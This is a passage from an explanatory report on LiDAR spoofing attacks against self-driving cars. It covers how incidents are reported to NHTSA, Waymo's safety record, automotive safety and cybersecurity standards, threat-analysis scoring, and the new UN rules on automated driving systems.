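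*Cooperative Perception for Safe Control of Autonomous Vehicles under LiDAR Spoofing Attacks* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023) proposes detecting attacks by comparing lidar scans between neighbouring vehicles, assuming that an attacker can usually target only one at a time. The method distinguishes false obstacles, removed obstacles and adversarial objects, estimates where the real obstacles are, and steers the car around the estimated positions. It requires a second vehicle that can see the same place and whose data the car can trust.

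The software can also slow the car instead of stopping it. Sato and colleagues recommend that autonomous driving companies develop fail-safe responses and suggest slowing down as a simple one, but they say the right response depends on the situation and remains an open problem. At 60 kilometres an hour on a dry road, a car with a one-second delay needs 36.5 metres to stop. At 30 kilometres an hour, it needs about 13 metres, so it can still stop if its camera recognises a pedestrian only at 15 metres. An attacker could then slow traffic at will, which is a nuisance but usually less dangerous than a collision or an emergency stop.

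When the camera and lidar disagree, the software would make better decisions if it had evidence of which sensor was at fault. If it recognises the noise from jamming in one part of the lidar scan, it can stop treating missing points there as an empty road and brake on the camera's evidence alone. A mirror or a complete false car leaves no such noise, so the software has no similar reason to distrust the lidar.

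## What crash and incident records show

Every lidar attack described so far was the work of researchers. As of early December 2026, no public record appears to confirm a malicious lidar attack on a public road. None appears in:

- the US federal crash reporting order and the government's 2026 review of it;
- a study of 977 US incidents involving self-driving vehicles between July 2021 and December 2024;
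- Waymo's published safety data up to June 2026;
- press accounts of Waymo's recalls since December 2025 and of California's freeway restriction in November 2026.

This list lacks Chinese and European crash records, and apparently nobody has published a search of the individual US crash reports for signs of sensor interference. The study of 977 incidents, *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), comes closest. It used the companies' descriptions to classify each incident by crash type, severity and main contributor, but it did not look for attacks, and none of its categories would have recorded one.

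### What companies have to report

The main US record of crashes involving automated driving systems and driver assistance comes from reports to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal agency for vehicle safety. NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) requires named manufacturers and operators to report certain crashes. It defines a crash as a physical impact that causes, or allegedly causes, damage, injury or death. The automated system must have been active at some point during the crash or in the 30 seconds before the impact.

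The rules treat the possible results of a lidar attack on a driverless car very differently:

| What happens | Does the company have to report it? |
|---|---|
| The car brakes for a false object and nothing hits it | No |
| The car stops for a false object and the car behind bumps it, causing $500 of damage and no injury | No |
| The same, with $3,000 of damage | Yes, by the middle of the next month |
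| The same, and an ambulance takes someone to hospital | Yes, within five days |
| The car brakes for a false object and two cars behind it collide, causing $3,000 of damage | Yes, if the company learns that its car may have contributed |
| The car misses a parked vehicle and scrapes it | Yes, by the middle of the next month |
| The car misses a pedestrian and bruises them | Yes, within five days |
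| The car misses a pedestrian for two seconds, then brakes in time | No |

A brief phantom stop does not appear in the federal data unless it leads to a collision, either with the car itself or between other vehicles, and sometimes even the collision is not recorded. The rules are looser for cars with driver assistance, which now carry many of the lidars on the road. Their makers have to report a crash only if it kills someone, sends someone to hospital, sets off an airbag or involves a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user. If such a car brakes for no reason and the driver behind hits it, causing $10,000 of damage, there may be no report.

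In *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), NHTSA decides against expanding its reporting order to cover near-misses without an impact, because this would add to companies' work. It calls the order an early-warning tool for finding safety defects and considers minor bumps less likely to provide useful information. This approach is reasonable for finding ordinary defects but works less well for attacks, because someone testing a laser on passing cars would probably cause many harmless stops before causing a crash.

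The agency also follows complaints, police reports and the media, and it can investigate incidents without a crash. It plans to turn the order into a permanent regulation, which would be an opportunity to revisit near-misses. (New UN rules impose reporting duties of their own.)

### Whether anyone would find the cause

A report to NHTSA contains a free-text account of the crash and fixed fields. The fields named in the order's text include damage, injuries, airbags, the vehicle's movement before the crash and whether data are available. None of them covers sensor interference, so an attack would appear in the report only if the company suspected one and wrote it down.

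The public might still not read about it. Companies can ask NHTSA to keep three items confidential: the software version, whether the car was within its operational design domain, and the free-text account. Teoh and colleagues found that nearly all the accounts had passages blacked out, and some were blacked out completely. NHTSA receives the full text but does not require an independent check of it. The agency says that checks would delay the reports and that it investigates further where necessary. Self-reporting has failed before. In 2024 NHTSA announced a settlement with the robotaxi company Cruise, which had not fully reported a crash involving a pedestrian.

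The company's recordings would be better evidence. An engineer with the point cloud could notice the noise from high-frequency removal or the unusual brightness of false points. If the company kept only the detector's bounding boxes, a removal attack would look like an ordinary missed detection. Even a complete point cloud might not reveal a mirror attack. The order requires a report but not the underlying sensor data, although NHTSA can request more during an investigation.

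Suppose 5 percent of attacks ended in a reportable crash, the company recognised the interference in a fifth of those crashes, and half of its explanations stayed public. On average, it would then take 200 attacks to produce one public record. These percentages are invented, but they illustrate why the absence of confirmed cases is weak evidence that nobody has tried an attack.

### Waymo's record in ordinary traffic

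The evidence on ordinary safety is much stronger. Waymo compares its crashes over 271.3 million driverless miles, up to the end of June 2026, with those of human drivers in the same areas. The rates are crashes per million miles, whoever was at fault:

| Outcome | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
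| Airbag opens in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |

The first row corresponds to about 3 crashes, compared with 58 expected at the human rate. The reduction in injury crashes ranges from 65 percent in Los Angeles to 90 percent in San Francisco.

The human figures come from police records for passenger vehicles in the counties where Waymo operates. Waymo gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. It also raises the human injury rate, because an estimated 32 percent of injury crashes are never reported to the police. Without this correction, the human rate would be about 2.6 and Waymo's advantage would still be about 74 percent.

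Teoh and colleagues, who work with the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body independent of Waymo, reached a similar conclusion with a different method. They counted only the Waymo crashes that they judged a reasonable person would have reported to the police, instead of adding unreported crashes to the human total. That left 64 crashes in about 50 million driverless miles, a rate 68 percent below that of human drivers. The judgement is subjective, and the study relied on Waymo's own mileage figures, but the two methods produced similar results despite having different weaknesses.

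Both comparisons cover surface streets but not freeways. Waymo gives no separate result for deaths because it has not driven far enough for a reliable one. The human average includes drunk and distracted drivers, so beating it does not prove that a car drives as well as an attentive person. In the independent study, nearly half of the Waymo cars in crashes were empty, which left fewer people to injure. The results apply only to Waymo, since other companies publish little or nothing about their mileage.

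Waymo's advantage over human drivers is smallest in rear-end crashes. At the human rate, Waymo would have had 169 rear-end crashes with injuries. It had 88, nearly half of all its injury crashes. According to Teoh and colleagues, Waymo's cars very rarely hit the vehicle in front, so in most of these crashes another vehicle probably hit the Waymo. An attack that injected a false object and made a car stop suddenly would produce the same kind of crash. Nothing suggests that attacks caused any of the 88, but a few crashes caused by attacks would be hard to notice among them.

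### Why the average says little about an attacker

The overall crash rate of a fleet is

r = (1 − q) × r₀ + q × rₐ

where q is the share of miles driven under attack, r₀ is the crash rate without an attack and rₐ is the rate during one. If q is tiny, r tells us almost nothing about rₐ.

Waymo's rate is 0.67 injury crashes per million miles. If someone attacked one mile in every 100 million and caused an injury crash every time, the rate would rise to 0.68, adding about three crashes to roughly 180. The rate already varies by more than that between cities for ordinary reasons, from 0.52 in Austin to 0.86 in Los Angeles. As long as attacks were rare, crash statistics would therefore be almost the same whether the attacks always worked or never did.

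Unlike a taxi fleet, an attacker can also choose the situation a car faces. In the 2025 driving tests, the researchers chose a straight, flat road and a known position for the pedestrian. An attacker could choose an equally convenient street, wait for a suitable car and try again with the next one. Safety then depends on how the car performs in that situation, however rarely it occurs in normal service.

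Waymo's trouble with construction zones shows how a fleet with a good average safety record can fail repeatedly in one situation. On 18 May 2026, seven of its cars drove between the cones into closed freeway lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area, according to Freedom Bunker's *Waymo Pulls Robotaxis Off Freeways Nationwide* (2026). Cars with the same software tend to make the same mistake, whereas human drivers differ in what confuses them. These errors have little effect on the safety comparison because it leaves out freeways and counts only crashes.

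### Failures to detect and failures to respond

Waymo paused its freeway rides after the May incidents and recalled all 3,871 vehicles in its fleet. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026) reports that the recall filing described more than a dozen entries into closed work zones. According to the filing, as Freedom Bunker quotes it, the cars failed to recognise the construction zone, gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway, or both.

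Engineers would fix these faults in different parts of the software. If the software does not recognise that cones close a lane, it needs better perception. If it recognises the closure but drives in to avoid another vehicle, the fault is in how its planning software ranks the two dangers. "Failing to recognise" a closure is also ambiguous, because a car can detect every cone and still not classify the lane as closed. A lidar removal attack resembles only the most basic version of this failure, in which the car does not detect the cones.

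A software update allowed the cars to return to the freeways from late July, but the problem came back. *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (Kelety, 2026) reports that three Waymo cars drove into a construction zone on 5 November. The next day, another tried to get past highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic in San Francisco. A video shows it signaling at one point as it tries to get around them. This suggests that it had detected the patrol cars but failed to recognize that they were holding back traffic, although Waymo has not published an explanation.

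On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways after incidents in construction zones, calling the cars "an imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then suspended freeway rides in its other markets. It says the incidents caused no collisions or injuries. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that the ban will last until Waymo shows that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other situations on the road. Press descriptions of these conditions do not mention deliberate interference.

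In other cases, public accounts do not make clear whether the vehicle failed to detect something or detected it and responded wrongly. CBS News reports that Waymo recalled about 3,000 vehicles in December 2025 after several had passed school buses with flashing red lights and extended stop arms. Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) mentions a recall of more than 3,000 vehicles over a software problem that led some of them into standing water. Water can reflect lidar beams away from the sensor, so lidar may have contributed to that problem, though the newspaper does not say so. None of these accounts identifies a lidar fault as the cause.

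The November incidents also show how an event without a crash can become public. Millions of people watched the video of the patrol cars, and a state agency acted within days. A car that stops for an invisible object on an empty street at night would attract far less attention.

### How manufacturers have answered the researchers

Manufacturers have said very little publicly about lidar attacks. Sato and colleagues informed 13 companies before publishing their 2025 driving tests. None appears to have since disclosed which of its products the attacks affect, whether it reproduced the attacks, or what it changed.

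The companies' silence is hard to interpret. A company may have found that its cameras and radar already prevent any dangerous reaction, or it may not have tested this. It may also be keeping an effective countermeasure secret so that attackers cannot design around it. In the United States, NHTSA says manufacturers must report a safety-related defect whether or not it has caused a crash. If a company decided that a weakness to lasers was such a defect, it would probably issue a recall, and the filing would be public. None of the Waymo recalls described here concerns such a weakness. A company that regards a laser attack as someone else's crime rather than a defect in its car may conclude that it has nothing to report.

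## What the engineering standards ask about manipulated sensor data

Separate road vehicle standards cover faults, inadequate performance and attacks. A roadside laser attack is hard to classify under them because the attacker deliberately causes the car to overlook an obstacle without damaging any part or breaking into any computer.

Suppose a driverless taxi travelling at 60 kilometres an hour approaches a car stopped in its lane. A laser beside the road erases the stopped car from the lidar data until the taxi is 30 metres away. If the brakes act one second later, the taxi hits the car at 34 kilometres an hour, even on a dry road.

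### Six standards and their scope

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published five of the six main standards, one of them jointly with the engineering association SAE International. The US safety organisation UL published the sixth.

ISO 26262 covers malfunctions, such as a burned-out laser in the lidar. The current edition dates from 2018, and ISO has sent a draft of the third edition's software part to its national members for comment. That draft still limits the scope to hazards from "malfunctioning behaviour" of safety-related electrical and electronic systems.

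ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (SOTIF, 2022), covers systems that perform inadequately even though nothing in them has broken. It applies to functions that depend on complex sensors and algorithms, which includes lidar recognition, but it excludes cybersecurity threats. Work on a new edition began in July 2026. The scope ISO has registered for the new edition contains the same exclusion, but its text is identical to the old scope and may be a placeholder.

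A separate standard, ISO/SAE 21434, *Road vehicles — Cybersecurity engineering* (2021), sets requirements for managing cybersecurity risks throughout a vehicle's life, from first concept to scrapping.

ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), extends ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to components that use AI. It covers unsafe vehicle behaviour caused by inadequate outputs, systematic errors or random hardware errors in these components. ISO/TS 5083, *Road vehicles* (2025), gives guidance on the whole automated driving system (ADS), the hardware and software that together perform the driving task. It applies to systems that can drive without constant human supervision under certain conditions, and it only outlines cybersecurity. ISO has already marked both documents for revision.

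UL 4600 covers the safety case for vehicles that operate without human supervision. Its scope includes misleading sensor data and malicious physical acts, but it leaves most details of information security to a separate security plan (UL, 2023).

All six standards are voluntary, although approval rules in many countries require cybersecurity processes similar to those in ISO/SAE 21434. The standards mainly describe how a company should work, not how well its lidar has to perform. ISO 26262 does contain some numerical targets, such as fewer than 10 random hardware failures per billion hours for the most dangerous hazards, but none of the six standards sets a maximum success rate for laser attacks.

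### The stopped car under each standard

The table shows how a company would probably handle the roadside laser under each standard.

| Standard | Who identifies the hazard | How they rate it | Evidence they produce | What happens to the laser case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Safety engineers | Severity, exposure and controllability | Tests of how the system detects and handles faults | Passes to cybersecurity, because nothing malfunctioned |
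| ISO 21448 | SOTIF engineers | Acceptance criteria that the company sets | Tests in difficult conditions | Passes to cybersecurity, because the act is deliberate |
| ISO/SAE 21434 | Cybersecurity engineers, with suppliers | Impact and attack feasibility | A documented risk assessment and tests of countermeasures | Stays here, but the remedy may belong to the safety team |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | The vehicle-level teams above | Requirements passed down to the AI component | Data reviews and test results | Depends on whether a requirement mentions manipulated data |
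| ISO/TS 5083 | The ADS developer | Safety objectives for the whole system | Tests before release and monitoring afterwards | Needs detailed work under the other standards |
| UL 4600 | The authors of the safety case | Whether they can argue that the risk is acceptable | An argument with supporting evidence | Partly passes to the security plan |

Any competent ISO 26262 analysis will include the hazard "the taxi does not brake for a stopped car", because a broken lidar could cause it. The hazard gets the worst controllability rating, since nobody on board can intervene. The resulting safety measures also help against some attacks. A car that stops when its lidar stops sending data will do so whether a wire has broken or an attacker has switched the sensor off. But these measures may not help if the lidar keeps running and only the stopped car's points are missing. The test vehicle in *Anywhere,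 Any-Stymie* made an emergency stop when malware cut off the point cloud, but collided with an obstacle when the malware removed only that obstacle's points.

Under ISO 21448, SOTIF engineers must address the loss of lidar points when another vehicle's lidar erases them by accident, but they can leave deliberate erasure of the same points to the cybersecurity team.

Responsibility for an attacker's mirror is even harder to assign, because each team may consider it the other's problem. ISO also excludes "deliberate actions that clearly violate the system's intended use" from ISO 21448. It calls such actions feature abuse, a term that fits a reckless user better than an outside attacker.

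Responsibility can also pass back to the safety team. The cybersecurity engineers may conclude that the best protection against the laser is a second type of sensor or a lower speed, but they cannot introduce either alone. ISO 26262 requires companies to ensure that safety and cybersecurity staff keep communicating, but it does not specify who has to test the lidar with a laser.

Cybersecurity work is also divided between the vehicle manufacturer and the lidar supplier. *Cyber Security and Software Updating*, a guide from the Vehicle Certification Agency, the British approval authority, refers manufacturers to Clause 7 of ISO/SAE 21434 for how to divide it. The supplier knows how the sensor responds to outside laser pulses, while the manufacturer knows how many missed scans lead to a collision. If the contract mentions only secure software and protected data connections, each company may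 assume that the other has dealt with laser attacks.

UL 4600 applies most directly, because its scope includes both misleading data and malicious acts. A company can't solve the problem simply by excluding lasers from the operational design domain, since UL requires it to argue that any such exclusion is safe. In UL's example, a company that excludes snow must still plan for an unexpected snowfall, though it may argue that this will be so rare that an occasional stop in the lane is acceptable. That argument doesn't apply to a deliberate attack. A car can also detect snow, whereas the taxi may have no sign that anything is missing.

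### A threat analysis for the roadside laser

The central procedure in ISO/SAE 21434 is threat analysis and risk assessment (TARA). Unger, Arzoglou and colleagues (2023), in *Risk Assessment Graphs*, describe seven steps, which the cybersecurity team could apply to the taxi as follows:

1. **Identify the assets.** The asset is the point cloud, and the property to protect is its integrity. If the team fails to protect it, the taxi may hit a stopped car.
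2. **Identify the threat.** Someone beside the road uses a laser to erase the stopped car's points.
3. **Rate the impact.** The scale runs from negligible through moderate and major to severe. A crash at 34 kilometres an hour could kill someone, so the team chooses severe.
4. **Analyse the attack path.** In the chain that Zhang and colleagues give for removal attacks, the laser makes the lidar detector miss the car, the fused result follows the lidar, and the planning software makes an error that ends in a collision. The team can look for ways to break each link.
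5. **Rate the attack's feasibility.** The team estimates how much the attack demands of the attacker.
6. **Determine the risk.** A matrix combines impact and feasibility into a value from 1 to 5.
7. **Decide on treatment.** The company can avoid the risk, reduce it, share it (for example through insurance) or accept it.

ISO/SAE 21434 allows several methods for the fifth step. One adds up five scores:

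total = time + expertise + knowledge + opportunity + equipment

More demanding attacks receive higher totals and lower feasibility ratings. In the example values that Unger and colleagues reproduce from the standard, a total of up to 13 means high feasibility, 14 to 19 medium, 20 to 24 low, and 25 or more very low. For a severe impact, these ratings give risk values of 5, 4, 3 and 2, respectively.

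### How the assumed attacker changes the result

The next table applies the example values to five possible attackers. The scores are illustrative, but a team could defend any row.

| Assumed attacker | Time | Expertise | Knowledge | Opportunity | Equipment | Total | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research team developing the attack | 17 | 8 | 0 | 4 | 7 | 36 | 2 |
| One expert following published work | 4 | 6 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 18 | 4 |
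| The same expert, but needing custom-built equipment | 4 | 6 | 0 | 4 | 7 | 21 | 3 |
| Experts from several fields following published work | 4 | 8 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 20 | 3 |
| Skilled non-expert with a ready-made device | 1 | 3 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 12 | 5 |

The knowledge score is zero because Cao and colleagues assumed an attacker could learn how a lidar behaves from public documents or by buying the same model. The opportunity score is moderate because the attacker needs a suitable stretch of road but doesn't need access to the taxi.

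The same laser and the same crash can therefore produce risk values from 2 to 5. Rating the equipment as custom-built instead of specialised lowers the value from 4 to 3, and assuming that the attack needs experts from several fields does the same on its own. Time has the largest effect, since if the expert needed up to six months instead of up to one, the total would rise from 18 to 31 and the risk would fall to 2. A company that gave the laser a low rating before 2023 may have been right at the time, but the rating needs regular review because each published attack reduces the time and expertise the next attacker needs.

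A team could also underestimate an attack's feasibility by treating the lidar's pulse fingerprint as confidential information that the attacker must obtain. The adaptive attack of 2025 works without knowledge of the fingerprint. Treating it as confidential would add 7 points and bring the expert's total to 25, which means very low feasibility.

Even the way a team describes the attack can change the rating. When several steps must all succeed, Unger and colleagues add the steps' scores. *Automating Function-Level TARA for Automotive Full-Lifecycle Security* (2025) also scores each attack method separately and adds up the scores along the path. A team might split the laser attack into preparing the equipment and using it at the roadside, and assign an expert to both steps. The expert's total would then rise from 18 to at least 20, even if the team caps expertise at its maximum of 8. The risk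 would fall from 4 to 3, although the attack has not changed.

The feasibility scores also do not measure how many people would want to carry out the attack or how well it works, though both matter for safety. A laser that hides the stopped car in 98 percent of scans gets the same score as one that hides it in 50 percent, if both require the same effort.

TARA is still useful despite these weaknesses, because the team has to write down assumptions that others can challenge. But a company that arrives at a value of 2 may accept the risk without testing its lidar, so the assumptions deserve as much scrutiny as the value itself.

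### Tampering with lidar data inside the vehicle

ISO/SAE 21434 is easier to apply when someone alters lidar data on its way to the onboard computer. A lidar sends its measurements in small packets, and one older Velodyne model needs about 175 for a full turn. *What Would Trojans Do?* (Hallyburton, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) studies attackers who reach this data through a wireless connection, a malicious software update or a compromised supplier. These attackers know the packet format but not the car's surroundings, and they must change the data in real time.

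The receiving computer can make some simple checks. It can check that the number of points in a scan falls between a plausible minimum and the known maximum, and that packets arrive at the expected intervals. If the lidar reports two echoes for each pulse, the computer can also check that they arrive in the right order.

Attackers can work within these limits. In simulations and on recorded data, Hallyburton and colleagues found that manipulated lidar data could cause emergency braking or collisions even in vehicles with cameras, while attacks on the camera alone had little effect on safety. A monitor that checked for disagreement between the sensors cut the success rate of false-object attacks to below 20 percent. When the software tracked objects separately in the lidar and camera data and then combined the tracks, fewer than 5 percent of attacks led to a safety-critical incident.

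Cybersecurity engineers also have a standard way to detect altered packets, called a message authentication code. The lidar calculates this short code from the data and a secret key, and the computer repeats the calculation. If someone has changed the packet without knowing the key, the two codes will not match. The code does not protect against the roadside laser, because the data are already wrong when the lidar calculates it.

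| Protection | Packets altered on the way | Malware inside the lidar | Roadside laser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authentication code for each packet | Detects the change | Little help; the lidar authenticates false data | No help |
| Digitally signed lidar software | No help | Blocks unsigned code, if the lidar checks signatures | No help |
| Checks of point count and timing | Detect crude changes | Detect crude changes | Probably no help |
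| Comparison with other sensors | May reveal the error | May reveal the error | May reveal the error |

The laser would probably pass the point-count check because it removes points from only a 20-degree sector, less than 6 percent of a full turn. That loss is unlikely to bring the count below a minimum set low enough to allow for open sky and empty fields.

Malware inside the lidar is an intermediate case. In *Anywhere, Any-Stymie*, Hallyburton and Pajic placed dormant malware in a sensor's software with help from engineers at the lidar manufacturer Ouster. A brief light signal activated the malware from up to 300 feet (about 90 metres) away, and also when the lidar was on a vehicle passing at 35 miles an hour (56 kilometres an hour). The experiment shows what such malware could do, but not how easily a criminal could install it without the manufacturer's help.

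Signing the software would not always prevent this attack. If someone inserts malicious code before the manufacturer signs the software, the signature will still be valid. The signature may also not cover calibration tables and settings that affect the measurements. Hallyburton and Pajic therefore recommend independent software audits, checks on suppliers, and runtime attestation, in which the lidar repeatedly proves to the vehicle that it is running approved code.

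The malware also shows a limit of the risk matrix. Suppose an attacker needs more than six months (19 points), several experts (8), strictly confidential knowledge (11), a rare opportunity (10) and specialised equipment (4). The total of 52 gives a very low feasibility rating and a risk value of 2, the same as for the research team with the laser. But one infected software version could reach thousands of cars, and the impact scale has no level above severe for an attack on a whole fleet.

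### Robustness, data and remaining errors in the detector

ISO/PAS 8800 leaves hazard analysis to the vehicle-level teams and applies once they have decided what the detector must achieve. The AI team then makes their requirements measurable, reviews its datasets, tests the detector and keeps collecting data after release. For further guidance, ISO refers to a separate technical report on the robustness of neural networks.

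AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) sets out a similar process in more detail. Richard Hawkins and colleagues at the University of York published it in 2021 as a free guide, not a formal standard. Developers work through six stages: scope, safety requirements, data, training, verification and deployment. At each stage they collect evidence and write down why it supports the claim that the component is safe.

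AMLAS distinguishes performance requirements, which define how accurate the component must be, from robustness requirements, which define the conditions under which it must stay accurate. For the taxi, a performance requirement might be to detect a stopped car in nine out of ten scans at 40 to 60 metres. A robustness requirement might be to achieve the same result when half of the lidar points from the car are missing. Developers have to choose and justify these numbers themselves.

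At 40 metres, half of a car's points would be about 85, but the adaptive laser attack can remove all of the car's points. Better training will not help a single-scan detector find a car that has no points. The AI team has to report this remaining error to the engineers responsible for the whole vehicle, who can add another sensor or limit the speed. For this step, AMLAS requires developers to record known errors and examine how the rest of the system handles them. However, if no requirement covers missing points, the team may never discover the error.

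Both methods also require developers to examine their data. Under AMLAS, developers check whether the data are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced. Careful reviewers could have found the KITTI labels behind the Shadow Hack, and could also question the cars pasted in by ground-truth sampling. But developers judge completeness against the operational design domain. If that domain does not include attacks, they can leave out manipulated scans and still call the dataset complete.

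AMLAS requires verification data that the developers did not use in training. This prevents them from tuning the detector to the test, but an attacker can search for inputs that no fixed dataset contains. Tests against attacks must therefore also search for the detector's weak points, in addition to using separate data.

### Why the standards set no pass mark

ISO/PAS 8800 lacks detailed requirements because ISO considers the uses of AI in vehicles too varied, and the technology too fast-moving, to prescribe what would make the remaining risk acceptably low. The document instead helps each project build its own argument that this risk is low enough.

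UL took a similar approach. Mobility Engineering's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard* quotes Phil Koopman, the lead technical contributor to UL 4600, as saying, "We're standardizing the safety case." Companies may choose their own sensors and software but have to justify their choices. The Robot Report says that UL 4600 contains no pass/fail criteria for safety. UL leaves law and public policy to determine how much risk society should accept.

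In *Anywhere, Any-Stymie*, Hallyburton and Pajic criticise ISO/SAE 21434 and UL 4600 for relying on suppliers to certify themselves, which they argue leaves a lidar with little independent review once it is in a vehicle. The criticism is somewhat harsh on UL 4600, which includes independent assessment of the safety case. But an assessor can review the company's documents without testing the lidar, so a gap in the company's testing may remain.

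UL also has a standard for lidar, UL 4740. According to UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Vehicles*, it covers resistance to dirt and vehicle fluids, security updates, and the protection of interfaces and networks. That description does not mention false light sent into the sensor.

A fixed pass mark would make products easier to compare and would force companies to test for attacks, but it could quickly become outdated. Hesai's XT32 might have passed a test based on the 2023 laser attack, but two years later the adaptive attack overcame the sensor's fingerprinting. A standard could instead require companies to test against the strongest published attacks and retest as new attacks appear, with the acceptable result set by regulators or in the safety case.

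## What regulators require before and after approval

The engineering standards are voluntary, but vehicle regulations are law. Governments enforce them in two main ways. The EU, the UK and Japan use type approval, in which an authority examines a vehicle type and certifies before sale that it meets the rules. The United States uses self-certification, in which the manufacturer declares that its vehicles meet the rules and the authority checks afterwards, mainly by investigating defects and requiring recalls.

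If a roadside laser can hide a stopped car from a driverless taxi and cause a crash, an approval authority could refuse to certify the taxi until the company shows how it would cope with such an attack. The US federal agency would probably learn of the weakness only after a crash, a complaint or a report by researchers. However, an approval authority can address the weakness beforehand only if it asks about lasers, and the new international rules seem to leave the decision to ask largely to its judgement.

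### The legal status of the new UN rules

On 24 June 2026, the UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations (WP.29) voted for the first worldwide rules on automated driving systems. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) describes two parallel texts with harmonised technical requirements. UN Regulation 185 falls under a 1958 treaty whose members recognise each other's type approvals, while Global Technical Regulation 26 falls under a 1998 treaty that also includes countries without type approval, such as the United States.

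Regulation 185 is not yet in force, despite the vote. When the United Nations (2026) notified the treaty's members on 30 July, it still called the text a draft. The regulation will be considered adopted unless more than a fifth of the members object within six months of that notice, so it can be adopted at the end of January 2027 at the earliest. It will then take effect immediately, except in countries that have objected or have said that they won't apply it yet.

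The global technical regulation has no such objection period, but it does not bind manufacturers directly. According to Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), each country has to put it into effect through its own rulemaking. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) states that a country may adopt all or part of the text. If a country decides that it cannot adopt the text, it notifies the forum in writing and gives the reason.

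A guidance document for both texts is also unfinished. *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026), from GlobalAutoRegs, a service that tracks vehicle regulation, lists the guidance for discussion at the forum's November 2026 session and possible adoption in March 2027. The guidance suggests what evidence would satisfy the rules but adds no new obligations.

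### What a manufacturer has to show

The UN rules require a manufacturer to have a safety management system, an organised way to find and control risks throughout the life of the automated driving system. UN News (2026) reports that the safety management system must pass an audit. The manufacturer must also present a safety case and monitor its vehicles after launch. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) adds that the manufacturer must test the driving system in simulation, on a track and on real roads. Simulation tools must meet credibility criteria, so a company can't rely on a simulated lidar without evidence that it behaves like a real one.

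The rules set few fixed targets. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the Japanese co-chair of the drafting group told the forum in March 2026 that the rules rely more on the management system, the safety case and monitoring than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria. This lets authorities approve very different designs, from a shuttle with six lidars to a car without any, but it also means that the regulation itself sets no limit on missed lidar scans.

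The general benchmark is a competent and careful human driver. On a strict reading, the taxi would fail it during the laser attack. Most of the lidars in the published experiments use infrared light that people cannot see, so a human driver would notice the stopped car and brake. However, draft guidance described by GlobalAutoRegs lets manufacturers choose how to apply the benchmark. A company could compare its crash rate with that of a large group of human drivers. Rare attacks would hardly change the company's rate, so the taxi could meet the benchmark even though it fails whenever someone uses the laser.

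The guidance divides driving into nominal, critical and failure situations, and a laser attack is hard to place among them. The stopped car is an ordinary obstacle, and no part of the taxi has failed. The situation becomes critical when a collision is close, but the software does not detect this because the lidar data show an empty road. A company could analyse all three kinds of situation thoroughly and still not consider an intact lidar that produces false data.

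False objects may come under a different provision, paragraph 6.1.2.3 of Regulation 185, which deals with unreasonable disruption to traffic. A taxi that stops for a false wall could block a lane for as long as the laser stays on. Under a British proposal for the guidance, ordinary interactions, such as waiting at a junction, would not count as unreasonable. Similar guidance would be useful on how long a car may stand in a lane because its sensors give conflicting readings.

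### Whether an approval test would include a laser

The public summaries of the UN rules mention no compulsory test in which someone attacks a sensor, but an assessor may still be able to include one. Before approval, assessors run confirmatory tests to check the manufacturer's claims. According to draft guidance summarised by GlobalAutoRegs (2026), they choose scenarios based on the automated driving function, its operational design domain and the scenarios in the safety case. They may also consider the system description, the safety concept and the company's safety claims. The scenarios can lie inside the operational design domain, at its boundary or outside it, and some tests can be virtual.

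An assessor could therefore ask what happens when all the points in a 20-degree sector disappear for two seconds, and could test this at low cost in a simulation with recorded data, without a laser. The simulation would show whether the taxi depends on its lidar to detect a stopped car, but not whether an attacker could make the points disappear.

This approach is weak because the assessor starts from the company's own documents. If the safety case does not mention lasers, the assessor has to think of them independently. The draft guidance on coverage is little help, as it suggests judging how complete the scenarios are by operating environment, driving skills, scenario type and traffic rules. The regulation can be more detailed than this. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026), one of its annexes describes the behaviour of animals as specifically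 as that of pedestrians and cyclists.

Even a written requirement may go untested. In September 2026, the UK pointed out that some requirements in Regulation 185 have no matching assessment provision, and some assessment provisions have no matching requirement. GlobalAutoRegs (2026) lists the UK's paper among those for the second phase of work, which is due to produce proposals by January 2029. In another paper, Japan asks whether end-to-end systems need their own rules, because the causes of their errors are harder to trace. An assessor may also be unable to check separately whether such a system has detected the stopped car.

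Radio interference is closer to an established approval test. UN Regulation 10, on electromagnetic compatibility, includes tests of whether a vehicle keeps working in strong radio fields. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R10*, a draft supplement would add the performance of automated driving sensors to the functions these tests cover. This could expose some of the weaknesses exploited in *PhantomLiDAR*, where radio signals erased lidar points or switched sensors off.

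Passing a general immunity test would not rule out an attack, because the test shows only whether ordinary radio sources disturb the car. An attacker can search for the frequency that affects one component most and place the antenna a metre away. Testers would also have to check the point cloud during exposure, because a lidar can continue sending data while most of its points are missing. The supplement does not cover lasers, but regulators could take a similar approach to them, defining a disturbance by its effect on the sensor and then examining whether the vehicle stays safe.

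### How UN Regulation 155 treats false signals

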